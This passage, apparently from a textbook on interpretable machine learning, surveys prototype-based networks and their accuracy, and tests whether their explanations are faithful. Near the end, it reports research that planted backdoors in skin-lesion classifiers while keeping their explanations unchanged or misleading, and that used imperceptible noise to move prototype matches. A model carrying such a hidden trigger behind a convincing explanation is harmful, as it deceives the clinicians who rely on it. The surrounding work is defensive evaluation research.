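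In the first stage, the encoder and the prototypes change together while the final weights stay fixed. Similarity to a species' own prototypes counts +1 and similarity to any other species' prototypes counts −0.5. Training minimises

$$\text{classification loss} + \lambda_1 \times \text{cluster cost} + \lambda_2 \times \text{separation cost}$$

The cluster cost is the smallest squared distance between any patch of an image and any prototype of the correct species, averaged over the training images. The separation cost is the negative of the same average for prototypes of the wrong species. If an image's smallest squared distance is 0.1 for the correct species and 0.4 for the wrong ones, it contributes 0.1 to the first average and −0.4 to the second. Training can lower the total by reducing the first distance or increasing the second, which moves patches closer to the prototypes of their own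 species and farther from the others.

At the end of this stage, a prototype is a list of numbers with no picture attached. The second stage, projection, replaces it with the network's encoding of the nearest patch from a training image of the same species. That patch can then be shown to the user.

Projection could change some predictions, but Chen and colleagues proved that it cannot change a prediction if the prototypes move only slightly and the leading species is far enough ahead. With ten prototypes per species, the lead must be more than 20 × log 2, or about 13.9 points, however little the prototypes move. The theorem therefore applies only to very confident predictions.

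The third stage adjusts only the final weights. With 2,000 prototypes and 200 species there are 400,000 weights, of which 398,000 link a species to another species' prototypes. A lasso penalty pushes these weights towards zero. Without it, the network could classify a bird as a sparrow because it does not look like a gull, which gives the user little information. Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, could not get enough of these weights to zero from a starting value of −0.5, so they set the starting value to 0.

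### Accuracy on birds in the first experiments

Chen and colleagues compared ProtoPNet with the plain networks that supplied its encoders. All of them used photographs cropped around the bird:

| Encoder | Plain network | ProtoPNet |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 74.6% | 76.1% |
| VGG-19 | 75.1% | 78.0% |
| ResNet-34 | 82.3% | 79.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 81.5% | 78.0% |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.5% | 80.2% |
| DenseNet-161 | 82.2% | 80.1% |

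Rudin described such networks as approximately as accurate as the originals. This is fair for DenseNet-121 but generous for ResNet-152, where ProtoPNet made about a fifth more mistakes. Adding the scores of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8%, close to the best models of the time. The combined model still adds points, but each species has 30 prototypes. Combining three plain networks would probably have raised accuracy too.

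Cropping improved accuracy a great deal. On full photographs, three ProtoPNets reached only 72.7% to 75.7% individually and 80.8% combined. On photographs of 196 car models, ProtoPNet came within 3 percentage points of the plain networks.

### Later designs and the faults they address

ProtoPNet's explanations are long. When Schlinge and colleagues retrained it on birds, an average of 1,348 of its 2,000 prototypes had similarity scores at least a tenth as high as the top score for a given photograph. A user who sees only the top five sees a small part of the weighted sum of similarities behind the prediction. ProtoTree replaces the sum with a decision tree that branches at each node on whether a certain prototype is present. If the tree is eight levels deep, the user follows at most eight comparisons.

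Giving each species its own prototypes causes another fault. Two species may have the same yellow throat, yet the separation cost pushes their throats apart in latent space. ProtoPShare merges similar prototypes after training, while ProtoPool lets species share them from the start. In ProtoPool, each species has a fixed number of slots, and each slot begins as a mixture of all the prototypes. During training, the mixture narrows until one prototype fills the slot. Schlinge and colleagues used 205 prototypes for ProtoPool on the bird data, about a tenth as many as for ProtoPNet.

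ProtoPool also changes the similarity score to discourage prototypes that match everywhere, such as a patch of sky. It subtracts the average similarity from the highest one. In the invented example above, the sparrow's head has similarities of 0.4, 3.9, 0.6 and 0.3, so its score is 3.9 − 1.3 = 2.6. A sky prototype with similarities of 3.9, 3.7, 3.8 and 3.8 would score only 0.1.

Prototypes that match the background remain a problem, as do duplicates. *Diverse by Design* (2026) gives an example in which five of ProtoPNet's prototypes matched the background and others repeated the same wing pattern. The paper's method pushes prototypes towards different features and, in one version, towards the bird itself. That version reached 81.7% on birds.

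ProtoPNet's patches are also rigid. Each prototype covers one cell of the grid, but a bird's head and beak change position relative to each other as the bird turns. Deformable ProtoPNet lets the pieces of a prototype move. According to *Decoupling Deep Learning for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2022), Gen-ProtoPNet allows larger rectangular patches, and XProtoNet lets the position and size of the matching area vary.

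A more basic fault is that nothing in ProtoPNet's training makes a prototype correspond to something a person would recognise as one thing. PIP-Net addresses this by making two altered copies of each training image, for example with different colours, and rewarding the network for assigning the same patch to the same prototype in both. The network could do this by assigning every patch to one prototype, so another term in the loss requires each prototype to appear at least once in every batch of images.

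PIP-Net stores no prototype vectors and needs no projection. At each location in its grid, the prototypes' scores sum to 1, and training pushes one score towards 1. None of the final weights is negative, so a match can only count in favour of a species. The user sees the ten training patches that best match each prototype. In Schlinge and colleagues' tests on birds, PIP-Net kept 858 of its 2,048 prototypes, and about 68 of them responded noticeably to a given photograph.

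Newer versions use vision transformers, image networks in which every patch exchanges information with the others. ProtoPFormer and ProtoViT adapt the prototype layer to them. Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues (2026), in *ProtoQuant*, leave the encoder unchanged, which saves the cost of retraining it, and work with either kind of network. Their method has two stages:

1. It learns a codebook, a list of typical patch encodings with about ten entries per class. Each training patch pulls its most similar entry towards it.
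2. It trains a final layer with no negative weights that turns the presence of each entry into points for each class.

Janusz and colleagues designed ProtoQuant partly for ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes and on which earlier prototype models had poor accuracy. They report ImageNet results competitive with those of other prototype models.

The following bird accuracies come from Janusz and colleagues and from Michalski, Wróbel and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Interpretability*:

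| Model | With ResNet-50 | With ConvNeXt-Tiny |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 84.5% | 88.4% |
| ProtoPNet | 79.2% | |
| ProtoPShare | 74.7% | |
| ProtoTree | 82.2% | |
| ProtoPool | 85.5% | |
| PIP-Net | 82.0% | 84.3% |
| ProtoQuant | 82.5% | |

ProtoPool's apparent advantage over the plain network may reflect differences in training, because the figures come from separate papers. When Schlinge and colleagues trained three of these models on the same data with ResNet-50, PIP-Net reached 74.0% accuracy, ProtoPNet 70.2% and ProtoPool 67.3%. They had expected lower accuracy because their set-up differed from the original ones, but the change in the models' order suggests that ProtoPool depends heavily on careful training.

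With the stronger ConvNeXt encoder, PIP-Net is four points behind the plain network. Large general-purpose encoders raise the standard further. *Learning Dynamic Evidence Routes for Vision Transformer Probing* (2026) reports 89.5% on the same birds with DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels. That classifier used the network's single summary of the whole image, while one that averaged the patches reached only 68.6%. Prototype models compare patches, so they may not benefit fully from such an encoder.

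### Letting experts correct the model

Users who can see a model's prototypes can object to them. Rudin and colleagues describe a model for mammograms (breast X-rays) in which one prototype matches text printed on the image, perhaps a doctor's note or a patient number that happens to occur with cancer in the training data. An expert can prevent, delete or replace such a prototype.

IAIA-BL, which Alina Barnett and colleagues published in 2021, is designed to prevent prototypes from responding to irrelevant parts of an image. It extends ProtoPNet to breast lesions and lets doctors mark the relevant pixels on training images. Training then penalises a prototype for responding anywhere else. Suppose a prototype has a similarity of 3.0 to the edge of a lesion and 2.5 to a label in the corner. An ordinary ProtoPNet uses only the maximum, 3.0, so the label doesn't affect the score, although it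 could have the highest similarity in the next image. With the penalty, the response to the label raises the loss, so training reduces that response. The drawback is that a specialist has to mark the images pixel by pixel, which takes a lot of work.

Later methods require less work from users. In a 2022 method for "concept-level debugging", users look at a few images to which a prototype responds and say whether the prototype is acceptable. The correction also applies to other images.

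Deleting a prototype after training is quick but can upset the balance between classes. If benign and malignant lesions have ten prototypes each and every match adds about 2 points, both classes can reach 20. After a doctor deletes four malignant prototypes that respond to text, the malignant class can reach only 12, and the model may miss cancers. Refitting the final weights can partly compensate. In 2021, Rudin and colleagues considered it an open problem to replace a bad prototype without retraining the whole model or making it less accurate. ProtoQuant lets users switch off a codebook entry without retraining, but it does not replace the entry.

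Automatically deleting prototypes does not always help. Chen and colleagues suggested removing prototypes whose nearest training patches come from several species, since these usually show background. When Schlinge and colleagues did this, the number of prototypes fell from 2,000 to about 1,892 and accuracy fell from 70.2% to 69.1%. They concluded that such prototypes still contribute to the predictions, although the drop in accuracy is smaller than the variation between their training runs. The remaining prototypes overlapped with the background about as much as before.

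Some prototypes are worth keeping but mix two things, such as a bird's head and its wing. Michalski and colleagues let users split them. The program copies the prototype, the user labels its patches A or B, and training adjusts only the two copies until each responds to one group. In their study, 54 people recruited online each looked at ten prototypes from PIP-Nets trained on birds, cars or pets. The program had picked these prototypes as the most mixed. For birds, participants agreed that 92% of the prototypes were inconsistent and judged 88% of the split ones more consistent than before. The task took them about six minutes. Splitting ten prototypes left the model's accuracy at 84.3%.

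These people had just labelled the patches, which may have made them more favourable to the result. For pets, they agreed on only half of the labels, possibly because the prototypes mixed more than two things. On a set of artificial birds, accuracy fell as the number of splits increased.

### Signals, video and language

Case-based networks can compare parts of any input that an encoder can divide into pieces. Researchers have built prototype versions for time series such as EEG recordings, for molecules, and for short texts. For texts, the encoder is a recurrent network that reads one word at a time. A 2021 network called DPNet compares short pieces of video with prototypes from real and faked footage. Rudin and colleagues still listed video as an open problem, because videos contain so much data that it is hard to find similar ones efficiently.

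Language models pose a different problem, which is the size of the final layer. They predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, from a vocabulary of tens of thousands. ProtoPNet's final layer has one weight for each pair of prototype and class, so 10,000 prototypes and 50,000 tokens would require 500 million weights. *Prototype Language Models* (Ley, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) avoids this with a family of models called PRISM. An ordinary language model produces a list of numbers, the hidden state, which its final layer converts into a score for every token. Each PRISM prototype is the same kind of list, so it can use the same final layer. If the hidden state has 2,000 numbers, 10,000 prototypes add only 20 million weights.

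At each position in the text, PRISM finds the few prototypes most similar to the hidden state and adds them up in proportion to their similarity. Whatever this sum fails to reproduce goes into a remainder, and the final layer scores both:

$$\text{token scores} = \text{remainder's scores} + \sum_{i} a_i \times (\text{scores of prototype } i)$$

The similarity *a*ᵢ is never negative. Ley and colleagues use the example of a story in which something broken "can be fixed with a little" followed by a blank. With invented numbers, the calculation for two possible words could look like this:

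| Source | Similarity | Points for "help" | Points for "glue" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype for repairs | 0.8 | 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 | 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 |
| Prototype for assistance | 0.6 | 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 |
| Remainder | | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Total | | 3.4 | 3.1 |

The model ranks "help" first. If a user switches off the prototype for assistance, the totals become 1.0 and 2.8, and the model ranks "glue" first instead. Ley and colleagues used this kind of suppression to remove unwanted behaviour without further training.

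PRISM is less transparent than ProtoPNet for two reasons. The remainder can contain information that no prototype explains, although training penalises its size. PRISM also has no projection step, so each prototype is the centre of a cluster of training passages rather than a particular passage. Ley and colleagues omitted this step because a context usually allows many next words, while a single passage shows only one. They measured how close each prototype was to a real context and found similarities of 0.94 to 1.00, where 1 is a perfect match.

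Ley and colleagues trained the models, which have between 130 million and 1.6 billion parameters, on up to 50 billion tokens. On average, the models matched ordinary models of the same size or came within 2.5 percentage points of them. Tracing an output to the training data was about 500 times faster than with post-hoc methods that used the same amount of memory. However, PRISM changes only the last step, so an ordinary transformer still produces the hidden state, and a user cannot follow how. *Prototype Transformer* (2026) makes a change deeper in the network, replacing self-attention, the mechanism by which tokens exchange information, with communication through prototypes.

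### Tables: KernelICL

Nearest neighbours began with tables, and a recent method returns to them with a learned latent space. TabICL is a neural network that its developers trained in advance on artificial tables. It reads a new dataset's training cases together with the case to predict, and answers without any training on that dataset. Its last step is opaque. Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026), in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, replace that step with a weighted average of past outcomes. Their method, KernelICL, calculates

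$$\hat{y}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, y_i, \qquad w_i \propto \exp\!\big(-\gamma \lVert h(x)-h(x_i)\rVert^2\big)$$

The outcome *y*ᵢ is 1 or 0, *h* gives a case's position in latent space, and the weights add up to 1. A larger γ puts more of the weight on the closest cases. Suppose three past patients have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and only the first two missed their appointments. The predicted risk is 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8, or 80%, and the clinic can look up all three records.

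This formula is the Gaussian version. A second version measures how well two lists of numbers align, and a third gives equal weight to the *k* nearest cases. TabICL normally encodes training cases differently from new ones, so two identical patients could end up far apart. To make distances meaningful, Miftachov and colleagues designed KernelICL to pass the training cases through the last part of the network again as if they were new.

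They tested it on 55 datasets with two possible outcomes, which had between 645 and 109,099 cases and between 3 and 970 features:

| Method | Mean accuracy | Share of training cases in effective use |
|---|---|---|
| TabICL, 32 runs averaged | 83.33% | |
| TabICL, single run | 83.05% | |
| KernelICL, alignment | 82.88% | 28.8% |
| KernelICL, Gaussian | 82.87% | 28.6% |
| KernelICL, *k* nearest, *k* tuned | 82.79% | 11.9% |
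| KernelICL, five nearest | 81.28% | 0.28% |

The differences between TabICL and the three tuned versions are not statistically significant. The fairest comparison is with a TabICL that had the same extra training but kept an opaque last step. That version reached 82.91%, so the readable last step lowered the score by at most 0.12 points.

The third column shows how many cases a user would have to inspect. Miftachov and colleagues measure this by perplexity, the number of equally weighted cases that would spread the weight just as widely. For weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, it is about 2.8. With 10,000 training cases, 11.9% means roughly 1,190 past cases behind one prediction, too many for a user to read. The version that uses five cases is easy to read but about two points less accurate than the TabICL ensemble.

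The learned distance still helps when the number of neighbours is small. In a test on 154 patients, some of whom had diabetes, predictions from five neighbours in KernelICL's latent space were correct for 75.3% of patients, compared with 68.8% for five ordinary neighbours. The patients KernelICL selected were more alike in blood glucose and body-mass index, the main risk factors, and less alike in skin thickness. A doctor can check such a pattern afterwards, but *h* is computed by a large neural network, so the doctor cannot tell from its formula why two patients count as similar.

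## Whether prototype explanations show what the model does

Rudin argues that the comparisons a prototype network displays are the model's own calculation, so there is no separate explanation that could be wrong. When ProtoPNet identifies a clay-coloured sparrow, checking this claim means asking whether the displayed points justify the prediction, whether the box on the photograph marks the pixels that produced the similarity score, and whether a person would find the two patches alike for the same reason that they lie close together in latent space. ProtoPNet's design guarantees only that the points sum to the class score, and users normally see just a few of those points.

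### How many prototypes justify a prediction

The usual display shows only the prototypes with the highest similarities. Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, use an invented example to show what can go wrong. A network tells emperor penguins from royal penguins with five prototypes:

| Prototype | Highest similarity | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal |
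|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor's beak | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Emperor's yellow neck patch | 3 | 10 | 0 |
| Black back and white belly | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| Royal's beak | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Royal's yellow crests | 2 | 0 | 15 |

The emperor penguin gets 10 + 30 + 7 = 47 points and the royal penguin 5 + 80 + 30 = 115, so the network predicts a royal penguin. If the display shows only the top prototype, the explanation is that the bird has a royal penguin's beak, and the reader can also infer that no other similarity is above 8. A second photograph with similarities of 6, 7, 1, 8 and 2 would get the same explanation but the opposite prediction. The royal penguin again gets 115 points, but the emperor penguin gets 137.

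Soria and colleagues look for explanations that rule this out. An abductive latent explanation is a set of facts about the latent representation such that every image with those facts gets the same prediction. To test a set of displayed prototypes, one gives each hidden prototype the value that most helps a rival class. If its weight is larger for the rival, it gets the highest value it could have, which is the lowest similarity on display. Otherwise it gets 0. The explanation is sufficient if the predicted class still wins against every rival:

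$$\sum_{j}\big(w_{j,\text{predicted}}-w_{j,\text{rival}}\big)\,a_j^{*}\;\ge\;0$$

Here *w* stands for the weights and *a*ⱼ* for the similarity of prototype *j*, either displayed or assumed in this way.

If the explanation shows only the royal penguin's beak, the first three prototypes could each score as high as 8 and the crests could score 0. The emperor penguin would then get 216 points and the royal penguin 120, so the explanation fails. Adding the second-highest prototype, the emperor's neck patch, limits every hidden score to at most 3. The emperor penguin then gets at most 30 + 30 + 21 = 81 points, while the royal penguin gets 15 + 80 = 95. Two prototypes are therefore enough, even though the neck patch is evidence against the prediction.

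Real networks need far more. Soria and colleagues trained ProtoPNets with ten prototypes per class and added prototypes in order of similarity until the explanation was sufficient:

| Images | Prototypes at the start of training | Average needed, correct predictions | Average needed, wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 100 | 8.8 | |
| Car models | 1,960 | 12.3 | 140.6 |
| Objects, 10 classes (CIFAR-10) | 100 | 36.9 | 61.9 |
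| Pet breeds | 370 | 67.9 | 122.8 |
| Bird species | 2,000 | 217.0 | 352.0 |
| Objects, 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 1,000 | 867.6 | 940.8 |

Showing ten prototypes is usually not enough to guarantee the model's prediction, except on the digits. But the test is strict, because it lets the similarities to the prototypes not shown take any combination of values, including some that no photograph could produce. The number of prototypes needed may therefore be lower.

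A second method uses distances to rule out some of the impossible combinations. If a patch is at distance 1 from one prototype, and that prototype is at distance 5 from another, the patch must be at least 4 away from the other. On CIFAR-10, this cut the average explanation for a correct prediction from 36.9 prototypes to 6.6 patch-prototype pairs. On birds, explanations still needed 671 pairs when the prediction was correct and all 98,000 when it was wrong. Soria and colleagues conclude that such explanations are too long for people to read, but that an unusually long one could warn users of a likely mistake.

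A more modest remedy is to tell users how much the display leaves out. *Tell me why* (2025) proposes measuring the share of the prediction's score that comes from the displayed prototypes. In the penguin example, the royal beak accounts for 80 of 115 points, or 70%. Showing the runner-up's total would also help, since the 70% figure is of little use if another species is only a point behind.

### Whether the box marks the right pixels

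An image network combines neighbouring information in every layer, so the numbers at one location in ProtoPNet's 7 × 7 grid may depend on the whole photograph, not just the small square that the location seems to correspond to. ProtoPNet does not account for this when it enlarges the similarity map and draws a box around the strongest part.

In *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*, Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023) tested these displays by hiding the pixels each one ranked as most important, up to 2% of the image, and measuring how much of the similarity remained. The similarity should drop sharply if it depends on those pixels. They compared the enlarged map with two methods that trace the similarity score back through the network to the pixels. Smoothgrads traces the score for several noisy copies of the image and averages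 the results, while prototypical relevance propagation (PRP) passes the score back layer by layer.

Their results for the prototypes' own training images, converted here into the average share of similarity that remained, were as follows:

| Network and images | Enlarged map | Smoothgrads | PRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet, cropped birds | 39% | 37% | 31% |
| ProtoPNet, cars | 46% | 34% | 31% |
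| ProtoTree, uncropped birds | 98% | 91% | 77% |
| ProtoTree, cars | 96% | 88% | 75% |

ProtoTree's standard display marked pixels that hardly mattered. The methods differ less for ProtoPNet on birds, probably because the images are cropped, so even a badly placed box is likely to land on the bird. PRP did best in all four rows, but it still left about three quarters of ProtoTree's similarity. It may still have picked the right pixels, because ProtoTree's prototypes seem to depend on larger areas. When Xu-Darme and colleagues hid more of the image, the similarity fell below a fifth of its original value once about 7% was hidden.

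A misplaced box can make a sound model look biased. With the enlarged map, 35.4% of ProtoTree's bird prototypes and 51.9% of the matching patches in test images seemed to miss the bird almost entirely. With PRP, both figures fell to 0.5%. An expert who trusted the original boxes might have deleted a third of the prototypes unnecessarily. Earlier work cited by Xu-Darme and colleagues found that imprecise boxes could also hide a model's reliance on something like a watermark. Some prototypes do show the background. In a ProtoPNet with the VGG-19 encoder, 10% of the prototypes missed the bird even when PRP was used to locate them, compared with 1.3% with ResNet-50.

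PRP makes the display more accurate, but it weakens Rudin's distinction between interpretable models and explained ones because it is a post-hoc saliency method, the kind of explanation she criticised with the photograph of a husky. The weighted sum is part of the model, but the picture beside each term is a separate explanation of that term. Unlike an ordinary saliency map, the picture explains one similarity score rather than the whole prediction, and deletion tests can measure how well it does so.

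Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, ran the reverse test. They left the box untouched and changed only the pixels outside it, using a program that searched for the small changes that would lower the similarity most. If the box contained everything that mattered, the similarity would stay the same. They measured four things:

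- how far the box moved
- what share of the similarity was lost
- how many prototypes of other species overtook the original one
- how much accuracy fell

In one example, the similarity score dropped by 75%, equivalent to a fall from 4 to 1, while the pixels in the box stayed the same. Such a search shows whether the surroundings can affect the score, but does not prove that they did in the unaltered photograph.

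To correct the misalignment, Sacha and colleagues train the network on each image twice, the second time with everything outside the active region hidden, and penalise any difference between the two similarity maps. They also cover or distort random rectangles in half the training images. They report that these changes reduced the misalignment in existing prototype networks.

### What counts as similar

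A correctly placed box shows where the match is, but not why the network scores the two patches as alike. The reason might be the shape of the beak, its colour, or a texture that nobody would notice. In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) argue that ProtoPNet's explanations make sense only if patches that look similar to a person get high similarity scores, and patches with high scores look similar to a person. They tested both conditions on images of birds.

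To find patches that score as similar but look different, they added noise too faint for people to notice, changing each colour value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. They chose the noise so that a prototype of a bird's head would match somewhere else in the photograph, such as the stomach. The network still identified the species correctly, but its explanation compared a head with a stomach. They tried this on 200 correctly classified photographs, counting a success if they could move the match for at least one of the top five prototypes. They succeeded on 99.5% of the photographs with the ResNet-18 encoder and 93.0% with ResNet-34.

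Neural networks are generally vulnerable to such noise, which rarely occurs by accident. Hoffmann and colleagues tried the usual defence of including deliberately disturbed images in training. The success rates fell to 34.0% and 27.0%, but accuracy on ordinary photographs also fell, from 75.8% to 56.3% and from 79.6% to 58.8%, a loss few users would accept.

Their other experiment is more realistic. They chose half of the 200 species at random and saved the training photographs of those species as heavily compressed JPEG files. Compression leaves slight traces that people barely notice. Something similar could happen in medicine if most of the cancer images came from one hospital and most of the healthy ones from another. Accuracy was high when the test photographs had the same pattern of compression, but not when all of them were uncompressed:

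| Encoder | Same species compressed as in training | No compression | No compression, after mixed training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 80.2% | 44.8% | 76.3% |
| ResNet-34 | 82.1% | 46.1% | 77.7% |
| VGG-19 | 81.1% | 49.6% | 76.3% |

The networks had learned to use the compression as a clue to the species. But the explanations showed ordinary parts of birds, so a user would have had no reason to suspect this. When the researchers removed the compression, similarity scores dropped sharply, although the photographs looked almost the same.

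The last column shows the remedy, which was to compress each training image with a probability of 50%, regardless of species. This restored most of the accuracy and made the similarities more stable, though not completely. But it works only for a nuisance the developer has already thought of. Hoffmann and colleagues present their results as a warning and do not reject prototype networks altogether.

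In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) took a ProtoViT for classifying birds and projected its prototypes onto patches from photographs of cars instead of birds. The resulting model classified birds with 85% accuracy by comparing them with parts of cars. Baniecki and Biecek point out that the substitution may be hard to spot when the display shows only small patches. The calculation uses only the encodings, so the model can be accurate even when a prototype's picture is meaningless to people.

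Baniecki and Biecek also built backdoors into PIP-Net models that classify skin lesions as benign or malignant. A backdoor is a hidden pattern that changes the prediction whenever it appears in an image. In a simple attack, one of the prototypes activates on the pattern, which reveals the backdoor. They trained models that changed the prediction but kept the original explanation, or displayed a misleading one that seemed to justify the change. An attacker would need to influence the training process or the data, so this is mainly a concern for a hospital that buys a model from someone it cannot fully trust.

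### What people make of the comparisons

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) asked 950 people, recruited online, to use the explanations in 19 studies of 50 people each. The studies covered ProtoPNet, ProtoTree and two heatmap methods, BagNet and GradCAM. BagNet is an interpretable network that adds up evidence from small regions of the image, and GradCAM is a post-hoc method for ordinary networks.

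In one task, participants saw a prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. In the other, they saw explanations for four possible species and had to pick the correct one. The researchers left out the names of the species so that people had to rely on the explanations. The results for birds were:

| Method | Believed correct predictions | Believed wrong predictions | Picked the correct species out of four |
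|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| GradCAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |

ProtoPNet's explanations persuaded people of wrong predictions more than half the time, though less often than those of the other methods. When people had to choose among four species, the post-hoc heatmaps helped them most. The last column covers only photographs that the model had classified correctly. On misclassified ones, GradCAM's figure fell to 26.4%, close to the 25% expected from random guessing. Kim and colleagues report no such figure for the prototype networks, so it is unclear whether prototypes would have helped more on the misclassified photographs, where people most needed help.

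Participants also rated how similar the matched patches looked. For ProtoTree, their ratings had practically no correlation with the network's scores (0.06). For ProtoPNet, the correlation was not statistically significant either. Participants answered 86.5% of the questions about a simple example tree correctly, so confusion about decision trees does not seem to explain ProtoTree's poor results.

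People liked having explanations even though these often failed to help them find mistakes. On average, they would switch to a model without explanations only if it was at least 6.2 percentage points more accurate in low-risk uses and 10.9 points in high-risk ones.

*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises the design of these studies. People's ratings of a vague notion like similarity vary widely. HIVE also hid the similarity scores and grouped the prototypes by species, a grouping that many of these networks don't use to reach a prediction. Kim and colleagues had simplified the displays because pilot participants found the full versions overwhelming. For ProtoTree, participants made only the last two decisions in a tree with up to ten. The studies therefore provide little evidence of how well an ornithologist would do with the complete display, but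 they show that laypeople cannot be expected to judge predictions reliably from matched patches.

### Measuring the quality of prototypes

User studies are slow, so researchers have also developed automatic scores. *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks* (2022) introduced two that rely on photographs with labelled body parts. The consistency score is the percentage of prototypes that match the same part, such as the head, in different photographs. The stability score is the percentage that still match the same part after someone adds noise to the image. Both scores address Hoffmann and colleagues' head-and-stomach problem, and developers can use them to compare designs. For example, *Post-hoc Part-prototype Networks* (2024) reports consistency scores 3.8 to 9.4 points higher than those of earlier networks, depending on the encoder, and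 stability scores 11 to 23.7 points higher.

A high consistency score does not show what the prototype responds to. A prototype that always matches the throat could be responding to its colour, texture or outline. In the compression experiment, a prototype that always found traces of compression on the same part of the bird would also score well.

A related measure, purity, is the share of a prototype's best-matching patches that show its most common body part. Michalski and colleagues list average purities on bird images of 0.44 for ProtoPNet, 0.35 for ProtoPool and 0.63 for PIP-Net, all with ResNet-50. PIP-Net reached 0.84 with the stronger ConvNeXt encoder. When Michalski and colleagues' program split the ten most mixed prototypes, purity rose from 0.84 to 0.90. Splitting less mixed prototypes would probably raise purity less.

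Schlinge and colleagues compared ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIP-Net on 22 measures and four datasets. Their results for car models and for ten kinds of animal show how much the length of an explanation depends on the task:

| Network | Accuracy, cars | Active prototypes per image, cars | Accuracy, animals | Active prototypes per image, animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 82.6% | 1,198 | 90.0% | 15.6 |
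| ProtoPool | 83.3% | 170 | 89.9% | 3.4 |
| PIP-Net | 85.8% | 69 | 91.4% | 70.8 |

A prototype is active if its similarity is at least a tenth of the highest in that image. PIP-Net was the most accurate on all four datasets, and its prototypes changed least when the researchers altered the images' brightness, contrast, colours and sharpness and added noise and compression. On birds, ProtoPNet had about one negative weight for every four positive ones, and ProtoPool had about one for every two, so users of those networks must also consider matches that count against a species.

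No network was best on every measure. On bird images, ProtoPNet's prototypes overlapped least with the background, while ProtoPool needed only three or four active prototypes to classify an animal. PRP's pictures were most reliable for PIP-Net and least reliable for ProtoPool. Consistency on birds was low for all three networks. A prototype often seemed to show one clear feature in a photograph and a different one in its nearest training image.

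PIP-Net's consistency was also much lower than expected from its purity. Schlinge and colleagues explain that purity considers only the ten best-matching training images, while they measured consistency across the whole test set. Users normally see those best matches, so a prototype may look more coherent to them than it is. Some of these scores might improve with the original training set-ups, especially for PIP-Net, whose grid was coarser than its designers intended.

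### How to check a finished model

Suppose a hospital receives a prototype network that classifies breast lesions. Before relying on its explanations, an analyst could do the following:

1. **Inspect every prototype.** The analyst lists all prototypes with a nonzero weight and looks at the best matches for each, along with some randomly chosen weaker ones. A radiologist then writes down what the patches have in common. If the radiologist can't name anything, or names two different things, the prototype needs splitting or replacing.
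2. **Add up the points.** For a sample of cases, the analyst prints the full totals for both classes and the share that comes from the prototypes on display. The worst-case calculation from the penguin example shows whether the displayed prototypes are enough to justify the prediction.
3. **Change the highlighted region.** The analyst hides the pixels that PRP marks as most important and, for comparison, an equally large area elsewhere. If the similarity falls from 4.0 to 0.5 in the first case and to 3.9 in the second, the display has found pixels that matter. The hidden area should be small, because a network may behave unpredictably when large parts of an image are missing.
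4. **Change everything else.** The analyst keeps the highlighted region and blurs, recompresses or replaces the rest. The similarity should hardly change. It is also worth recompressing or brightening the whole image, since a clue such as compression may be present inside the region as well.
5. **Test the people who will use it.** Radiologists judge a set of cases with and without the explanations, and the set must include enough wrong predictions to show whether the explanations help to catch them. Asking whether they find the explanations convincing is not enough, because HIVE's participants found many wrong ones convincing.
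6. **Look for prototypes of text or background.** The analyst searches for matches to labels, rulers, image borders and empty areas, using PRP so as not to be misled by a badly placed box. To find out whether a suspicious prototype matters, the analyst can erase the label from images that have one and paste it into images that don't. If predictions change, someone has to correct the model and repeat the checks, preferably with images from another hospital, where the same label is less likely to go with the same diagnosis.

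## Testing the finished model: accuracy and human use

Rudin's case for interpretable models depends on two testable claims. The first is that a readable model usually loses little or no accuracy, and the second is that people can use it well. Researchers have tested accuracy on hundreds of datasets. They have tested human use much less, and some of the results conflict with the assumption that a clear model makes people more careful.

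### What a fair comparison requires

A fair test of interpretable models against black boxes needs strong methods on both sides and the same effort spent on tuning each. Testing only a linear model can make interpretable models look worse than they are, and using an untuned neural network can do the same to black boxes. Some early comparisons of greedy and optimal trees were unfair because the critics tuned only the greedy trees.

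The test data must also play no part in building the models. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) describes a comparison of ten methods on the same data, split into 60% for training, 20% for tuning and 20% for testing. The researchers repeated this with five random seeds and looked at the test results only once per run. The reference model was an explainable boosting machine (EBM), a generalised additive model whose curves come from many small boosted trees.

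Leakage occurs when a feature reveals the outcome. Suppose the clinic's records include a column for "sent a letter about rebooking", which staff send only after a missed appointment. Every method will predict almost perfectly, so the comparison will show no difference between simple and complex models. But the clinic needs the prediction before the appointment, when the column is still empty.

Small differences in accuracy may also be due to chance. Suppose one model makes 200 mistakes on 1,000 test cases and another makes 180. The comparison depends only on the cases that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. If there are 100 of these, split 60 to 40, the difference of 20 is twice its standard deviation of √100 = 10, and a gap that large would arise by chance only about one time in twenty. If there are 300, split 160 to 140, the standard deviation is about 17, and the gap could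 easily be due to chance.

Even a perfect comparison on a fixed dataset tests only part of Rudin's claim, because it leaves out the corrections that people make to the data after reading a model. Rudin reports that these corrections mattered more than the choice of algorithm in the project on New York's electrical grid.

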